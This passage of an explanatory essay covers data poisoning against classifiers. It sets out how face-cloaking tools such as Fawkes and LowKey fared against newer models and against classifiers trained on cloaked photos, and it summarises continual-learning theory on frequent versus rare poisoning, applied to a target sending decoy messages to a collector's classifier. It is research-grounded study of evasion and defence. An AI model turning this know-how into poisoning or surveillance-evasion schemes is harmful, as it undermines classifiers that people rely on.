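| Altered by LowKey | 0.6% | 2.4% | 0.1% |

LowKey provides the strongest evidence for cloaking because Cherepanova and colleagues tested it on real services they couldn't inspect, and with a much larger gallery than the Fawkes test used.

### The model builder can wait

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) replied in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that such tests do not account for later training methods. A user alters a photograph once, before posting it, but the model builder keeps the copy and can apply every later method to it. The alteration therefore has to work against all future models.

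The simplest response is to wait for a newer model that the poisoning doesn't fool. The first public version of Fawkes, which people had downloaded more than 500,000 times, substantially raised the error of only one of the networks tested, the one it was built to fool. An updated version caused 100% errors on a newer network but failed against MagFace, a face model that had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had adapted to faces. That model misidentified 16% of LowKey users' photographs, and its accuracy on clean data was 92%.

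Switching to a better tool doesn't fix photographs already altered with the old one. The new version of Fawkes had fooled one network completely, but that network's error rate was only 6% when half of a user's photographs carried the old alteration and half the new one.

In ordinary object recognition, altered pictures also fool newer networks less often. Pictures altered to fool four networks from around 2015 reduced the rate at which those networks placed the right label among their top five guesses from 93% to 0%. On the same pictures, the rate was 36% for a network from December 2015 and 86% for one from October 2020.

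A model builder can use public cloaking tools to train a model to recognize the people who use them. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used the tools to alter photographs of people outside the test, then trained a network to give the altered and unaltered versions similar representations. Before this training, the network misidentified users of the tools 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for other people. Afterwards, it misidentified them no more often than it did the average person. The researchers also trained a detector that found altered photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so a model builder could discard those and keep any unaltered ones.

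One unaltered photograph was enough to break the protection in their tests, a much lower threshold than the 15% for Fawkes. Part of the gap is probably due to their matching method, which gives a new photograph the name of its single nearest neighbour, so one unaltered example can determine the result however many altered ones there are. They also suggest using only photographs posted before the first cloaking tools appeared, just as one could train on messages from before the deception began.

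Their experiments tested one protected user at a time and used curated photographs, which may have made the model builder's task easier. They also concede that a tool with secret randomness for each user might defeat training on public examples, although nobody had built one and waiting would still work against it.

### A target that keeps writing

The reply depends partly on a fact about faces that doesn't carry over to messages. An altered photo of a face, like an unlearnable picture, still contains the original. A decoy message may contain nothing genuine except habits the target failed to suppress. A later model might pick up those habits, which is a real risk for a target that wrote 1,800 decoys by itself, but the target may not have left any.

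Faces also change little. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues cite evidence that a model trained on photographs of someone at 20 can reliably recognise them at 30. The same argument applies to a target whose writing stays the same, if the collector has enough honest messages from before the deception. But nothing about the target's business prevents it from changing how it writes, which would make those messages less useful.

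The photographs a face model has to recognise come from security cameras or strangers, whereas the target of a message classifier writes both the training messages and the ones the classifier later reads. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exclude cases where the target controls the later inputs from their argument, and say that changes made at this stage favour the attacker because the defender has to commit to a model first. Ulixes makes this kind of change, altering only the new photograph and leaving the stored ones alone. Cilloni and colleagues report that it can lower the accuracy of some models by more than 90%. Even a training class with no poison in it wouldn't protect the collector from this.

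The reply therefore holds for messages that the collector already has. Any later model can reread the stored traffic and find messages that earlier models missed, which also gives the learner late corrections. If a target sends five messages a day and the first miss is corrected two years later, the target will have sent 3,650 messages by then. The reply doesn't hold for new messages, because the target chooses them after the learner has trained its model.

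The target has to choose which habits to change without knowing which features the model relies on, because it can't test its messages against the collector's classifier. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that people who alter their photos to evade face recognition similarly can't tell whether the alterations worked, because the model is private. The collector loses this advantage if the target can tell from the collector's actions which messages raised an alarm.

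### Guarantees when poisoning continues

In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) study a model that updates on one example at a time. With a fixed probability ε, an adversary supplies the example, and it can see every earlier state of the model before choosing. They treat the adversary's choices as a sequence of moves in a game and compute an upper limit on the long-run average damage that any strategy can do.

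A simple case shows how the limit depends on ε, the fraction of examples that are poisoned. Suppose a learner estimates an average by moving a small step towards each new example. If the adversary always supplies the same point, at distance R from the true average, the estimate settles around a point εR from the true average. The error is 0.05R with 5% poison and 0.9R with 90%, as in the target's class. An adversary who reacts to the current estimate can do at least as much damage.

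Bose and colleagues computed certified limits on the damage poisoning can do to linear classifiers that distinguish two types of images. With 1% to 5% of the examples poisoned, every attack they tried did less damage than this limit. The limit applies only to estimates of averages and linear classifiers so far. Computing it also requires the distribution of clean data, so the collector could use it for the ordinary class but not for the target's class.

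*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) observes that most standard defenses assume a small fraction of the data is poisoned, so they don't suit models that train on a sequence of datasets.

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, work out when a model trained on poisoned data can still approach the best achievable error. Their learners train on one batch at a time and are penalized for moving far from the previous model. They call poisoning frequent if it affects a fixed share of all batches, and rare if it affects a fixed number however long training lasts. Poisoning is bounded if the change allowed in each poisoned batch grows more slowly than the number of batches. It is shifted if the changes push in a consistent direction instead of averaging out to zero.

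| Poisoning | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Frequent and shifted, even if bounded | none |
| Frequent and unbounded | none |
| Rare, even if unbounded and shifted | error converges |
| Frequent, bounded and not shifted | error converges quickly |

The negative results show that on some problems no learner of this type can guarantee convergence, but a different type of learner might still succeed. When poisoning is frequent and shifted, the learner can't distinguish malicious changes from legitimate ones, so any setting strict enough to keep out the poison also keeps out legitimate changes.

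If the collector retrains every month and the target sends decoys about the same invented subjects every month, the poisoning is frequent and shifted, and the error is not guaranteed to converge. If the target stops after 18 months and the collector continues, the 18 poisoned batches count as rare, and the error can converge.

Hu and Duan's defense for rare poisoning has to distinguish a poisoned batch from an honest one that is correcting a model distorted by earlier poison, since either can change the model a lot. Their test combines the last two updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything before them, and it rejects a batch that looks wrong. It relies on honest batches leading to similar models, so if the target's writing changed with a new job, the test would presumably reject the first honest month in the new style.
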